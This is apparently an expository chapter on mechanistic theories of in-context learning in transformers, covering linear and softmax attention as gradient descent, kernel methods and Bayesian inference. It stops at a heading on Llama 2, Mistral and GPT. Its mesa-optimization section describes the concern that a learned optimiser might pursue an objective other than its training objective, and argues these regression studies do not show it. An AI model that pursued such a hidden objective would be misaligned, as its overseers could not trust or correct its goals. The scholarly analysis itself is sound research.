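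Larger transformers do better. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on linear problems with 20 variables. Models trained on inputs with a fixed covariance handled moderate changes in variance but failed when the variances increased by a factor of 4 or 9. Training on varied covariances helped, but these models still did worse than least squares at the largest scale. The error also jumped when a prompt was longer than any in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the position vectors are the cause, because training doesn't update the vectors for positions it never uses.

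### Deeper stacks and GD++

Stacking the construction gives one gradient step per layer, as in the small example. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention networks with two or more layers, the networks usually did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

A variant that they call GD++ matched the networks much better. Besides updating the labels, each layer transforms every input:

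$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

where the columns of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs and $\gamma$ is a number that training sets. This takes only a small change to the construction. The top left block of $W_V$ becomes the identity, and the matching block of $P$ becomes $-\gamma I$.

The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when the error surface is much steeper in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ measure this steepness, and GD++ turns each into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to about 1.5 and one step size suits both directions. With a single input variable there is only one direction, so this benefit doesn't apply. The transformation also resembles the start of a series for a matrix inverse, which brings GD++ closer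 to Newton's method.

The evidence is strongest for a two-layer network that uses the same weights in both layers. It matched GD++ on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones did not increase the error. A five-layer network with separate weights also gave almost the same predictions as GD++, but only after the researchers tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. Averaging the weights did increase the error in this case, so the match is mainly in the predictions rather than the weights. For networks with more than two layers, the researchers also clipped all token values to between −10 and 10, in both the transformer and the gradient descent they compared it with. Clipping limits how much the two can differ on large inputs, which makes their out-of-distribution agreement less impressive.

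The theorems are weaker for deep networks too. Ahn and colleagues found the lowest-error weights for two layers, but only among symmetric matrices with most entries fixed at zero, and only when inputs and coefficients are standard normal. These weights implement two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For any number of layers, they assumed that the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the true coefficients have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Under this assumption, weights that implement preconditioned gradient descent, with one step per layer, are a critical point of the training error, and a less restricted set of weights has a critical point that generalises GD++. The training error is locally flat at a critical point, but it may be lower elsewhere, and training may never reach that point. In experiments with three layers, training found weights of the predicted form,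 with an error close to zero.

### One formula with three names

The trained layer's prediction, $x_*^\top A\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$, has appeared in this section as gradient descent. It also fits the other two comparisons.

At $w = 0$, the gradient of $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$ is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$. One gradient descent step preconditioned by $A$ therefore gives the coefficients $A\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$, and applying them to the query gives the linear attention formula.

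Moving the query inside the sum gives the kernel estimator $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathcal{K}(x_*, x_i)\, y_i$, with $\mathcal{K}(x_*, x_i) = x_*^\top A\, x_i$. If $A = \Sigma^{-1}$, this is the estimator in the proof by Han and colleagues, except that it uses the plain input instead of their text summary $\mathrm{vec}(T_x)$.

The theorem's version, which divides by the sum of the scores, agrees with it only if the average score is one. On a long prompt, that average approaches $x_*^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean input. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$, as the proof requires, then $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ is the vector of least-squares coefficients for predicting the constant 1 from the input. So the average score tends to one for every query exactly when some fixed weighted sum of the features always equals 1. The simplest way to ensure this is to include a constant feature, as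 in a regression with an intercept.

In the small example, the two versions gave 6 and 3.3. Adding the constant feature changes the inputs to (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). The scores become −2 and 4, their average is 1, and both versions predict 6.

Han and colleagues' assumptions don't provide such a feature, since all the entries of $T_x$ tend to shrink for rarer texts. Han and colleagues also call $\Sigma$ a covariance, which equals the average of $xx^\top$ only if the features have mean zero. If they do, the average score tends to zero, and dividing by it makes the prediction unstable. The theorems about linear attention assume inputs with mean zero, so the trained layer can match only the version that divides by $n$.

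**As Bayesian inference.** With a standard normal prior on the coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the Bayesian mean is the ridge prediction, which can be written as

$$x_*^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, I\right)^{-1}\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$$

On a long prompt, the average in the bracket approaches $\Lambda$ and the noise term disappears. The inverse is then close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, and so is $A$ if the training prompts were long. On short prompts the predictions differ, because the Bayesian formula inverts a matrix computed from the prompt, while $A$ is the same for every prompt. Agreement on long prompts is weak evidence, since any method that eventually finds the true coefficients will agree with the Bayesian answer.

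*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives what a softmax head computes on a very long sequence, calls the result a one-step Bayes estimator, and then identifies it with one step of gradient descent. Strictly, the head's output is only proportional to the gradient step, by a factor that depends on the query.

A close fit to the shared formula therefore can't show which of the three descriptions is correct. For a single linear layer, the intermediate steps can't show this either, because software can compute the same output from the same weights in two ways. It can multiply the query by each input, giving scores of 3 and 6, and then add up the labels weighted by those scores to get 30, which looks like a kernel method. It can also add up the products of inputs and labels first, giving 10, and then multiply by the query to get 30, which looks like gradient descent.

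The descriptions differ in what they predict beyond the formula. Gradient descent predicts that a second layer will work on the errors left by the first, while a single kernel average has no second step. Bayesian inference predicts how the answer to a short prompt changes with the demonstrations' inputs, and a single linear layer does not match that prediction.

### Mesa-optimization

von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a learned model that is itself an optimiser, as distinct from the base optimiser that trains it. One of their main concerns was that such a model might pursue an objective different from the one in training.

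In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use the term more narrowly, to mean a gradient-based procedure that a network acquires in training and uses to fit a model to its context. They trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences from simulated dynamical systems, for example $s_{t+1} = Ws_t$ with a new matrix $W$ for each sequence. These sequences contain no labelled demonstrations, but each element can serve as the label for the one before it.

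A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. Deeper networks need a different construction, because each token attends only to the elements before it and stacking gradient steps gives a biased and slower method. In this construction, successive layers approximate $(SS^\top + I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$, where the columns of $S$ are past elements and $1/\lambda$ is a ridge penalty. One gradient step on the result then gives the ridge regression answer.

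The evidence that trained networks do this is suggestive. The errors of seven-layer softmax transformers closely followed those of seven steps of the constructed method, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers. Probes could also read the next element and the preconditioned inputs more accurately from later layers. But any good deep predictor would probably have similar errors, and neither result shows that the network uses the information the probes read.

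A more direct test replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. For inputs with enough dimensions, this barely changed the error except in the first layer, which copies neighbouring elements together. When the same networks received ordinary regression prompts, this copying paired each label with the next, unrelated input as well as its own, and the error rose briefly before it fell.

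Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied when training provably produces a model that performs gradient descent in context. They trained one layer of linear attention under gradient flow. The starting weights are zero except for one block in each combined weight matrix, which is a multiple of the identity. The sequences follow $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, where $W$ is diagonal and its diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value one. If the coordinates of the first element are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and finite moments, training converges to weights that implement one gradient descent step on the sequence so far.

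Zheng and colleagues proved that this step still can't recover the true rule when the first element is standard normal. As with rescaled inputs, no fixed step size works for all sequences, because each coordinate keeps its initial size throughout the sequence and a gradient step multiplies its prediction by the square of that size. They also proved that without their condition on the first element, or a restriction on the weights, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

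These experiments show that training a network only to predict can produce a learning procedure inside it, which is one part of what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. They aren't evidence that a transformer has a general inner goal. The objective in these studies is squared error on the current sequence, which is closely tied to the training objective, and the fitted coefficients disappear when the sequence ends. The constructed attention layer performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions without calculating that error, comparing alternative actions or looking ahead to their consequences, and a single layer can be described equally well as a kernel estimator. Regression on synthetic sequences can't show whether a network could acquire an objective of its own that guides its behaviour across tasks.

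## Softmax attention as gradient descent with a kernel

*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* explains that linear attention learns only the linear part of a nonlinear function, and the rest acts as extra label noise. Gradient descent can also learn nonlinear functions if it adjusts a whole function and replaces linear regression's dot product with a kernel. Softmax attention can carry out a closely related procedure.

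### Gradient descent on a function

Functional gradient descent starts from a function $f_0$ that is zero everywhere. If the loss is half the total squared error on the demonstrations, one update with step size $\eta$ is

$$f_{l+1}(x) = f_l(x) + \eta \sum_i \big(y_i - f_l(x_i)\big)\, K(x_i, x)$$

The bracket is the current error on demonstration $i$. The update spreads each error to other inputs according to their similarity to $x_i$.

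The formula follows from ordinary gradient descent. Every kernel is a dot product of features, $K(x, x') = \varphi(x)^\top \varphi(x')$, though there may be infinitely many features. A gradient step on the linear model $w^\top \varphi(x)$ adds each error times $\eta\,\varphi(x_i)$ to $w$, and the dot product of this change with $\varphi(x)$ is the sum above. With the linear kernel $x^\top x'$, the features are the inputs themselves, so the update is ordinary gradient descent for linear regression, which the linear attention construction performs.

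For the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, take a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a step size of 0.5. The errors start at 2 and 4, and the kernel score between the inputs 1 and 2 is 0.61. The first update therefore gives $f(1) = 0.5\,(2 + 0.61 \times 4) = 2.21$, which is too high because the neighbouring demonstration has a larger label. Later updates correct this:

| Updates | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
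| 1 | 2.21 | 2.61 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 3.24 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.46 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 3.89 | 2.45 |
| Limit | 2 | 4 | 2.58 |

The fitted function eventually passes through both demonstrations, but its prediction at 3 is far from 6. A sum of Gaussian bumps fades to zero away from the data, so more updates can't make it continue the line.

A smoother needs only the original labels, which one attention layer can bring to the query. A second gradient update also needs the errors that remain at every demonstration after the first. The demonstrations have to attend to one another to compute these errors, and the query can use them only in the next layer. In this kind of construction, each update therefore takes one layer.

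### Convergence and early stopping

Let $K$ also stand for the table of kernel scores between demonstrations. If the step size is less than 2 divided by the table's largest eigenvalue, and the table has an inverse, the prediction at the query converges to

$$k_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

This is kernel ridge regression with no penalty.

Stopping early has a similar effect to adding a penalty. For the component of the labels along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, gradient descent fits a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^l$ after $l$ updates, while ridge regression with penalty $p$ fits $\lambda/(\lambda + p)$. Both methods fit components with large eigenvalues almost fully and shrink those with small ones. For small eigenvalues, the fractions are roughly $\eta l \lambda$ and $\lambda/p$, so $l$ updates correspond to a penalty of about $1/(\eta l)$.

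In the example, the average of the two labels has an eigenvalue of 1.61 and their difference has one of 0.39. Two updates capture 96% of the average and 35% of the difference. A fit with the corresponding penalty of 1 captures 62% and 28%, so the correspondence is only rough. Still, it implies that extra layers weaken the implicit penalty, which can make predictions worse when the labels are noisy.

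### Building the updates into a transformer

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) generalised von Oswald and colleagues' construction to any kernel. Its attention layer uses $K(x_i, x_j)$ as its weights, without the softmax division. The query and key matrices leave the inputs unchanged, and the value matrix passes on only the label entry, multiplied by $-\eta$. Each layer then performs exactly one functional gradient update, whatever the demonstrations are. A layer can also combine heads with different kernels by using the sum of their kernels.

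Cheng and colleagues proved that this construction becomes optimal as the number of layers grows, if the labels are noiseless draws from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the attention kernel. The prediction then converges to the Bayesian mean, $k_*^\top K^{-1} y$, which has the lowest possible average squared error. (The proof requires a step size below the largest eigenvalue of $K$, which seems to be a slip, since a step size of 1.5 meets that condition in the example above but makes the errors grow.) With only a few layers, a different kernel may do better. If the labels are noisy, the Bayesian mean includes a ridge penalty, so running the updates to convergence is no longer optimal.

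Softmax attention differs by a division:

$$f_{l+1}(x) = f_l(x) + \eta\, \frac{\sum_i \big(y_i - f_l(x_i)\big)\, K(x_i, x)}{\sum_j K(x_j, x)}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the first layer is exactly a kernel smoother, and each later layer smooths the remaining errors. In the small example with the kernel $\exp(xx')$, the prediction at 3 is 3.91 after one layer, 4.06 after two and 4.20 after three, and it approaches 4.96 as layers are added. The second layer already takes the prediction above the largest label, which a single smoother over the labels can't do.

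To test the theory, Cheng and colleagues trained small transformers on labels from Gaussian processes with known covariances. Among the attention types other than softmax, the one that matched the covariance was the most accurate. On labels from the exponential kernel, softmax attention did better than exponential attention with three layers and at least six demonstrations. With 14 demonstrations, this advantage nearly disappeared by six layers. With six demonstrations, exponential attention was the most accurate at five or more layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that softmax makes more progress per layer but uses the data less efficiently.

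They also proved that weights of the constructed form are a stationary point of the training error, under restrictions on the weights and symmetry assumptions about the data. In another theorem, they dropped the main restriction and allowed each layer to transform the inputs as well, much as GD++ does. In their experiments, training consistently found weights of the predicted form. They suggest that one transformer with several kinds of head could handle many families of functions without knowing the family in advance. However, they retrained the network for each family, so the experiments don't show a single trained network doing this.

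### A match that holds for any weights

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, proved that the output of any softmax attention layer equals the prediction that a linear model on the features of the exponential kernel makes after one gradient step. The model's training inputs are the key vectors, and its targets are the value vectors.

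The theorem needs no special weights or token format, so it holds even for an untrained layer. The loss is unusual because it decreases as the dot product between prediction and target grows, rather than as the error shrinks. Its gradient therefore doesn't depend on the model's current predictions, and a second step would not correct the first. The softmax denominator varies with the query, so the loss needs a different scale for each query. Like the smoother identity, this result gives a way to describe attention but is not evidence that training produced a particular learning algorithm.

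### Classification with one softmax layer

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, looked for kernel gradient descent in the trained weights of a single softmax attention head with no multilayer perceptron. In the main experiment, each prompt had 100 demonstrations in five classes. Each input was a point on a sphere in five dimensions, and its class was that of the nearest of five hidden "class vectors", which were redrawn for every prompt.

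They proved that the head can take one step of kernel gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Write each label $y_i$ as a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Starting from zero, the model gives every class the same probability, so the step adds a multiple of $K(x_i, x_*)$ to the score of each demonstration's class. (It also subtracts the same amount from every class, which has no effect on the final probabilities.) With softmax attention, the class scores are

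$$c_\eta\, \frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(c_\sigma\, x_i^\top x_*/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_j \exp(c_\sigma\, x_j^\top x_*/\sqrt{D})}$$

where $D$ is the token length, $c_\sigma$ sets the kernel's width and $c_\eta$ sets the step size. The denominator makes the effective step smaller when many demonstrations lie near the query. These queries are often close to a boundary between classes, so less confidence is appropriate.

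The researchers chose both constants by searching for the lowest loss on 10,000 prompts, without using the transformer's predictions, which makes the comparison stronger than one that tunes a formula to imitate the model. The formula and the trained head had almost the same loss, entropy and probability for the correct class on individual prompts. In ten dimensions the match was slightly worse, apparently because training had not finished.

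The trained weights also resembled the construction. In three dimensions, constants read from the weights, $c_\eta = 7.15$ and $c_\sigma = 31.07$, reproduced the model's predictions well, while values of 5 and 25 did noticeably worse. But there is no proof that training reaches these weights, and in some runs the head instead attended to the demonstrations furthest from the query and subtracted their labels. This isn't gradient descent with a valid kernel, because if every point on the sphere has the same similarity to itself, a valid kernel can't give distant points a higher similarity than identical ones.

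Learning the kernel's width mattered more for accuracy than varying the step size. Kernel gradient descent with a single tuned step size was about as accurate as the softmax head, though its probabilities were less well calibrated. A softmax head with a width fixed in advance did much worse.

However, the formula is also a kernel smoother applied to the class labels and multiplied by $c_\eta$. As with a single layer of linear attention, even a perfect fit can't show which description is better.

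### Logistic regression over many layers

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) studies a process with many steps. Each input is labeled +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane it lies on. The transformer has to output a vector $\theta$ perpendicular to that plane, rather than the label of a particular query. It has one softmax head per layer and no multilayer perceptrons.

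Let $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that $\theta$ classifies a demonstration correctly when $\theta^\top z_i$ is positive. The loss is the average of $\exp(-\theta^\top z_i)$, which Zhang and Cao use in place of the usual logistic loss. Dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives a softmax average, so one step of normalised gradient descent is

$$\theta_{l+1} = \theta_l + \alpha \sum_i \frac{\exp(-\theta_l^\top z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\theta_l^\top z_j)}\, z_i$$

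A softmax layer can compute this exactly. Its attention weights measure how badly the current $\theta$ fits each demonstration, rather than how similar the demonstration is to a query, as in a kernel method. If one demonstration has $\theta^\top z_i = 2$ and another has 0, they get 12% and 88% of the weight. With more layers, the direction of $\theta$ approaches the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap.

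Zhang and Cao also proved that a single layer trained to imitate a step of plain gradient descent, which does not divide by the loss, converges to a layer that takes a normalised step. The result assumes zero initial weights, normally distributed inputs and enough demonstrations. They suggest this means transformers may learn algorithms different from the ones they are trained to imitate. A less surprising explanation is that softmax always divides by a sum. The loss is also almost the same for every long prompt in their training distribution, at about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ for inputs with variance $\sigma^2$, so plain and normalised steps are nearly proportional there.

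The difference appears when the same trained layer runs repeatedly. On new input distributions, its successive outputs stayed very close to those of normalised gradient descent and gave better estimates than plain gradient descent. Zhang and Cao proved that, for a broad class of distributions and with enough layers, the error in the direction of $\theta$ is roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of input variables and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The trained weights specify the steps, so nobody had to fit a formula to the model's predictions. The proof doesn't cover training all the layers together, although a 20-layer network that Zhang and Cao trained this way had weights of the predicted form.

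### What a fixed kernel misses

Kernel methods learn slowly when the label depends on only a few of many directions and the kernel treats all directions alike. In *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) compared kernel methods with transformers on such a problem. Each label is a polynomial of one weighted sum of the $d$ input variables. The weights change from task to task but always lie in the same $r$-dimensional subspace, which the transformer can discover during pretraining on many synthetic tasks.

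| Method | Demonstrations needed for a polynomial of degree P |
|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression with a standard kernel | About $d^P$ |
| Any method that sees only the prompt | At least about $d$ |
| Pretrained transformer | A power of $r$ that grows with $P$, regardless of $d$ |

The theorem covers a multilayer perceptron followed by one layer of linear attention. One gradient step turns the perceptron's neurons towards the shared subspace, and a second stage of training fits the attention weights. The transformer finds the subspace during pretraining, so the number of pretraining tasks has to grow as a power of $d$.

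The guarantee is weaker than it may appear from the table, because its error bound becomes small only when the number of demonstrations is well above $r^{4P}$. It therefore improves on $d^P$ only if $r$ is smaller than the fourth root of $d$. Results were more favourable in the experiments, where Oko and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on tasks with $r = 8$. The model's error hardly changed when $d$ rose from 16 to 32 and 64. It also needed fewer demonstrations than kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel in both cases they compared, $d = 16$ and $d = 32$.

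### Learning the kernel in pretraining

The kernel comparison describes how a model uses its features but not where they come from. One reply is that pretraining learns the kernel. The transformer in Oko and colleagues' theorem predicts

$$\hat{y}_* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\, \varphi(x_i)^\top \Gamma\, \varphi(x_*)$$

where the multilayer perceptron computes the features $\varphi$ and the attention layer supplies the matrix $\Gamma$. Both are fixed after pretraining. If $\Gamma$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, as in the proof's construction, this is one step of functional gradient descent with a learned kernel. The comparison is therefore between a kernel chosen without knowledge of the tasks and one that pretraining has adapted to them. A kernel machine trained on whole prompts, like Turnbull and Simon's, also has access to earlier tasks, so the lower bound for methods that see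 only the prompt doesn't apply to it.

*Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (2024) studies a similar arrangement, in which a perceptron learns features shared by all the tasks and linear attention does regression on those features. Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, found that the size of a single block limits the kernel it can express. A deeper transformer can spread a richer kernel over several blocks and update one group of features at a time.

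This reply works less well if the features depend on the prompt. In *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*, Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) proved that a pretrained softmax layer can find the relevant direction for each new task from the demonstrations alone. Its attention weights depend on the labels as well as the inputs, so the layer does not use one fixed kernel for all prompts. In their experiment on a cubic polynomial, a six-layer GPT-2 model needed about 2.2 times as many demonstrations when the number of input variables doubled. The theoretical factor for standard kernel methods is eight.

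We can still describe the transformer as constructing a new kernel for every prompt, but we can predict little from this description without specifying how the kernel depends on the demonstrations.

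## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The Bayesian account of in-context learning assumes that each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random, and that training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Under these assumptions, the model's best possible output is the posterior predictive, whatever its architecture.

For example, a bag might hold equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 25% of the time and one that lands heads 75% of the time. Each training sequence records the tosses of one coin from the bag. After a single head, Bayes' rule gives a 75% chance that the coin is of the second kind, so the probability of another head is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. A model trained only on the sequences, with no description of the bag, ends up with the same number, because 62.5% of the training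 sequences that start with heads continue with heads, and log loss is lowest when the forecast equals that frequency.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give a short general proof. Let $p$ be the posterior predictive and $q$ the model's forecast, both for the label $y_*$ given the demonstrations and the query. The average loss splits into two parts:

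$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y_*)] = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is uncertainty that no model can remove. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they are equal. If training minimises squared error instead, the best output is the mean of the posterior predictive, which is the ridge prediction in Mahankali and colleagues' setting.

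### An optimum, not a procedure

The argument establishes which answers are best, but not how a model computes them. In the coin example, a lookup table of frequencies would give the Bayesian forecast without representing the two kinds of coin. The argument also doesn't establish how close training gets to the optimum.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, put limits on the remaining distance. For squared error, they split a model's average error into the "Bayes gap", which is its distance from the Bayesian prediction, and the posterior variance, which even a perfect Bayesian would have. They studied a simplified transformer whose attention gives every demonstration equal weight. It computes $m$ features of each demonstration, averages them, and passes the average and the query to a feed-forward network. After training on $N$ prompts of length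 $p$, its Bayes gap is at most of order

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the dimension of an input-label pair and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. More features let the network approximate the Bayesian answer better, but it then needs more training data.

Despite the paper's title, the theorem describes only the network's predictions, and the proof doesn't require the network to reach them by holding a set of hypotheses and reweighting it. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest error on the training prompts.

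### When "Bayesian" says something

Calling a language model Bayesian is almost uninformative without further assumptions. The product of a model's next-token probabilities is a joint distribution over whole sequences, and each next-token probability is that distribution conditioned on the tokens so far. Every such model, even one with random weights, therefore updates coherently under its own joint distribution.

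The claim gains some content if the sequence is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden task from a prior and then drawn the examples independently from that task. An exchangeable sequence model is therefore equivalent to a Bayesian one. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) builds on this equivalence, which it calls "tautological".

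A model can satisfy exchangeability without learning from its context. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance even after a hundred heads in a row is still Bayesian if their prior assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair. For a useful test, researchers have to specify the possible tasks and the prior over them, which they can do for synthetic tasks but not for internet text. Even with synthetic tasks, it is unclear which prior a model uses when it has been trained on finitely many of them.

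### Text as a mixture of hidden concepts

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed a distribution for text that would make in-context learning possible. The distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, of the kind Han and colleagues later used for their kernel formula. Each document has a hidden concept that determines which hidden Markov model generates it. To predict a document well, a language model has to infer this concept from the text so far, and it can then infer a prompt's concept in the same way.

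Their example is this prompt, with each sentence on its own line:

Albert Einstein was German / Mahatma Gandhi was Indian / Marie Curie was

The shared concept is a short biography, in which a nationality follows a name. In a real biography, an occupation might come after "German", but in the prompt another person's name does. This makes the whole prompt improbable under the pretraining distribution, so standard results about Bayesian learning don't apply directly.

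Xie and colleagues proved that inference can succeed anyway. After $n$ demonstrations $S_n$, a wrong concept $\theta$ has its prior weight relative to the right concept $\theta^*$ multiplied by $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta))$, where

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x_{\text{query}} \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x_{\text{query}} \mid \theta^*)}$$

Here, concepts are distinguishable if each demonstration's evidence outweighs the misleading effect of an unnatural break. In that case, $r_n$ tends to a negative number and the weights of the wrong concepts vanish. For example, if a typical demonstration favours the right concept by a factor of 20 and a break favours a wrong one by at most a factor of 5, the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one falls by at least a factor of 4 per demonstration, or about 1,000 after five.

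The theorem states that, under this condition, the most probable label becomes the correct choice as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. When some concepts are too similar to tell apart, further theorems show that the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each demonstration, so longer inputs help even if they add no new labels.

These results are about the distribution of the text. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has learned this distribution perfectly, so no transformer appears in the proof. The main theorem covers only the top-ranked label and doesn't guarantee that that label's probability is right.

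To test the theory on real networks, they generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens, and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training data came from only one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 demonstrations. The LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network without attention.

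| Model | Parameters (millions) | Loss on held-out documents | In-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 | 1.50 | 60.2 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 | 1.33 | 81.2 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 | 1.33 | 84.7 |
| LSTM | 28 | 1.35 | 95.8 |

The LSTM was slightly worse than the larger transformers at predicting ordinary documents but much better at in-context learning. This is a problem for any simple use of the log-loss argument. Training improves predictions on the training documents, and prompts are so unlike those documents that two models with almost the same loss can make very different predictions on them.

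Reordering four demonstrations also changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings the model did better with no demonstrations than with a few, perhaps because the prompt's unusual structure lowered accuracy at first.

### Networks trained to make Bayesian predictions

The mismatch disappears if the training data look exactly like the prompts. Müller and colleagues used this idea to build prior-data fitted networks. They chose a prior, repeatedly drew a task and a small data set from it, hid some of the labels, and trained a transformer to predict them. The trained network predicts labels for a new data set in a single pass. It has no position encodings, so the order of the examples can't affect its answer.

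Gaussian processes provide a strict test because their exact posterior predictive is known. In plotted examples, the network's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss stayed close to the optimum on data sets of up to 2,000 points. When the Gaussian process had unknown settings and no exact formula was available, the network had a lower loss than two standard approximations. It was also more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other.

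This is good evidence that the network's outputs match those of Bayesian inference, across the whole predictive distribution and not only its mean. It doesn't establish that the network uses the same algorithm, because the network learns to output the posterior predictive directly, and neither training nor prediction requires computing a posterior over tasks.

**Changes in the tasks.** The Bayesian view also helps to explain when a model trained in this way should cope with a different mix of tasks. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, considered a transformer trained on regression functions of varying smoothness. They proved that its error on a new mix, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most

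$$4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi) + 1\big)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2B$$

Here $R$ bounds the size of the functions, $\mathcal{E}$ is the transformer's extra error over the Bayesian predictor on the training mix $\pi$, and $B$ is the Bayesian predictor's error on the test mix $\mu$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the two mixes differ. Suppose one type of task made up 1% of training but makes up all of the test. Then $\chi^2 + 1$ is 100, and the first term is ten times as large as it would be if the two mixes were the same. A bigger transformer with more training data can make $\mathcal{E}$ small enough to compensate.

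The second term doesn't depend on the transformer. Ma and colleagues showed that it shrinks at the best possible rate for each level of difficulty, so a model trained on a mixture needs fewer demonstrations for smooth functions than for rough ones. But if the test tasks never occurred in training, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, which is consistent with the failure on unseen concepts in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

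Wakayama and Suzuki found that when the inputs have a different distribution from those in training, the Bayes gap can grow in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Bayesian ideal describes a trained network's behavior only where training has brought the network close to that ideal.

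### The martingale property

Because the prior of a pretrained language model is unknown, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every exchangeable Bayesian forecast must have, whatever its prior. For all $n$ and $k$,

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

After the model has seen $n$ examples, its forecast for the next example must equal its forecast for a later one, averaged over all the examples it might generate in between. This equality is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a random process whose expected future value always equals its present value.

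If examples are exchangeable, swapping example $n+1$ with example $n+k$ doesn't change any probability, so the current forecast must equal the average of the possible forecasts after the next example, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 and the prior on its bias is uniform, the chance of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3. If that toss is heads, the chance becomes 9/13, and if it is tails, 8/13. The average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, which is again 2/3. Imagining a toss provides no information about the coin, so on average it shouldn't change the forecast.

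Without this property, a model's predictions can drift as it conditions on data it generated itself. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, in which a company has results for 50 and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the predictions drift during the simulation, the predicted outcome for a patient depends on whether the model simulates that patient first or last.

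Passing the test doesn't prove that a forecaster is an exchangeable Bayesian. For example, a forecaster could move the predicted chance of heads 10% of the way towards each new result, up after heads and down after tails. This forecast never drifts on average, but it gives recent tosses more weight, so the order of the tosses matters.

### Tests on Llama 2, Mistral and the GPT models

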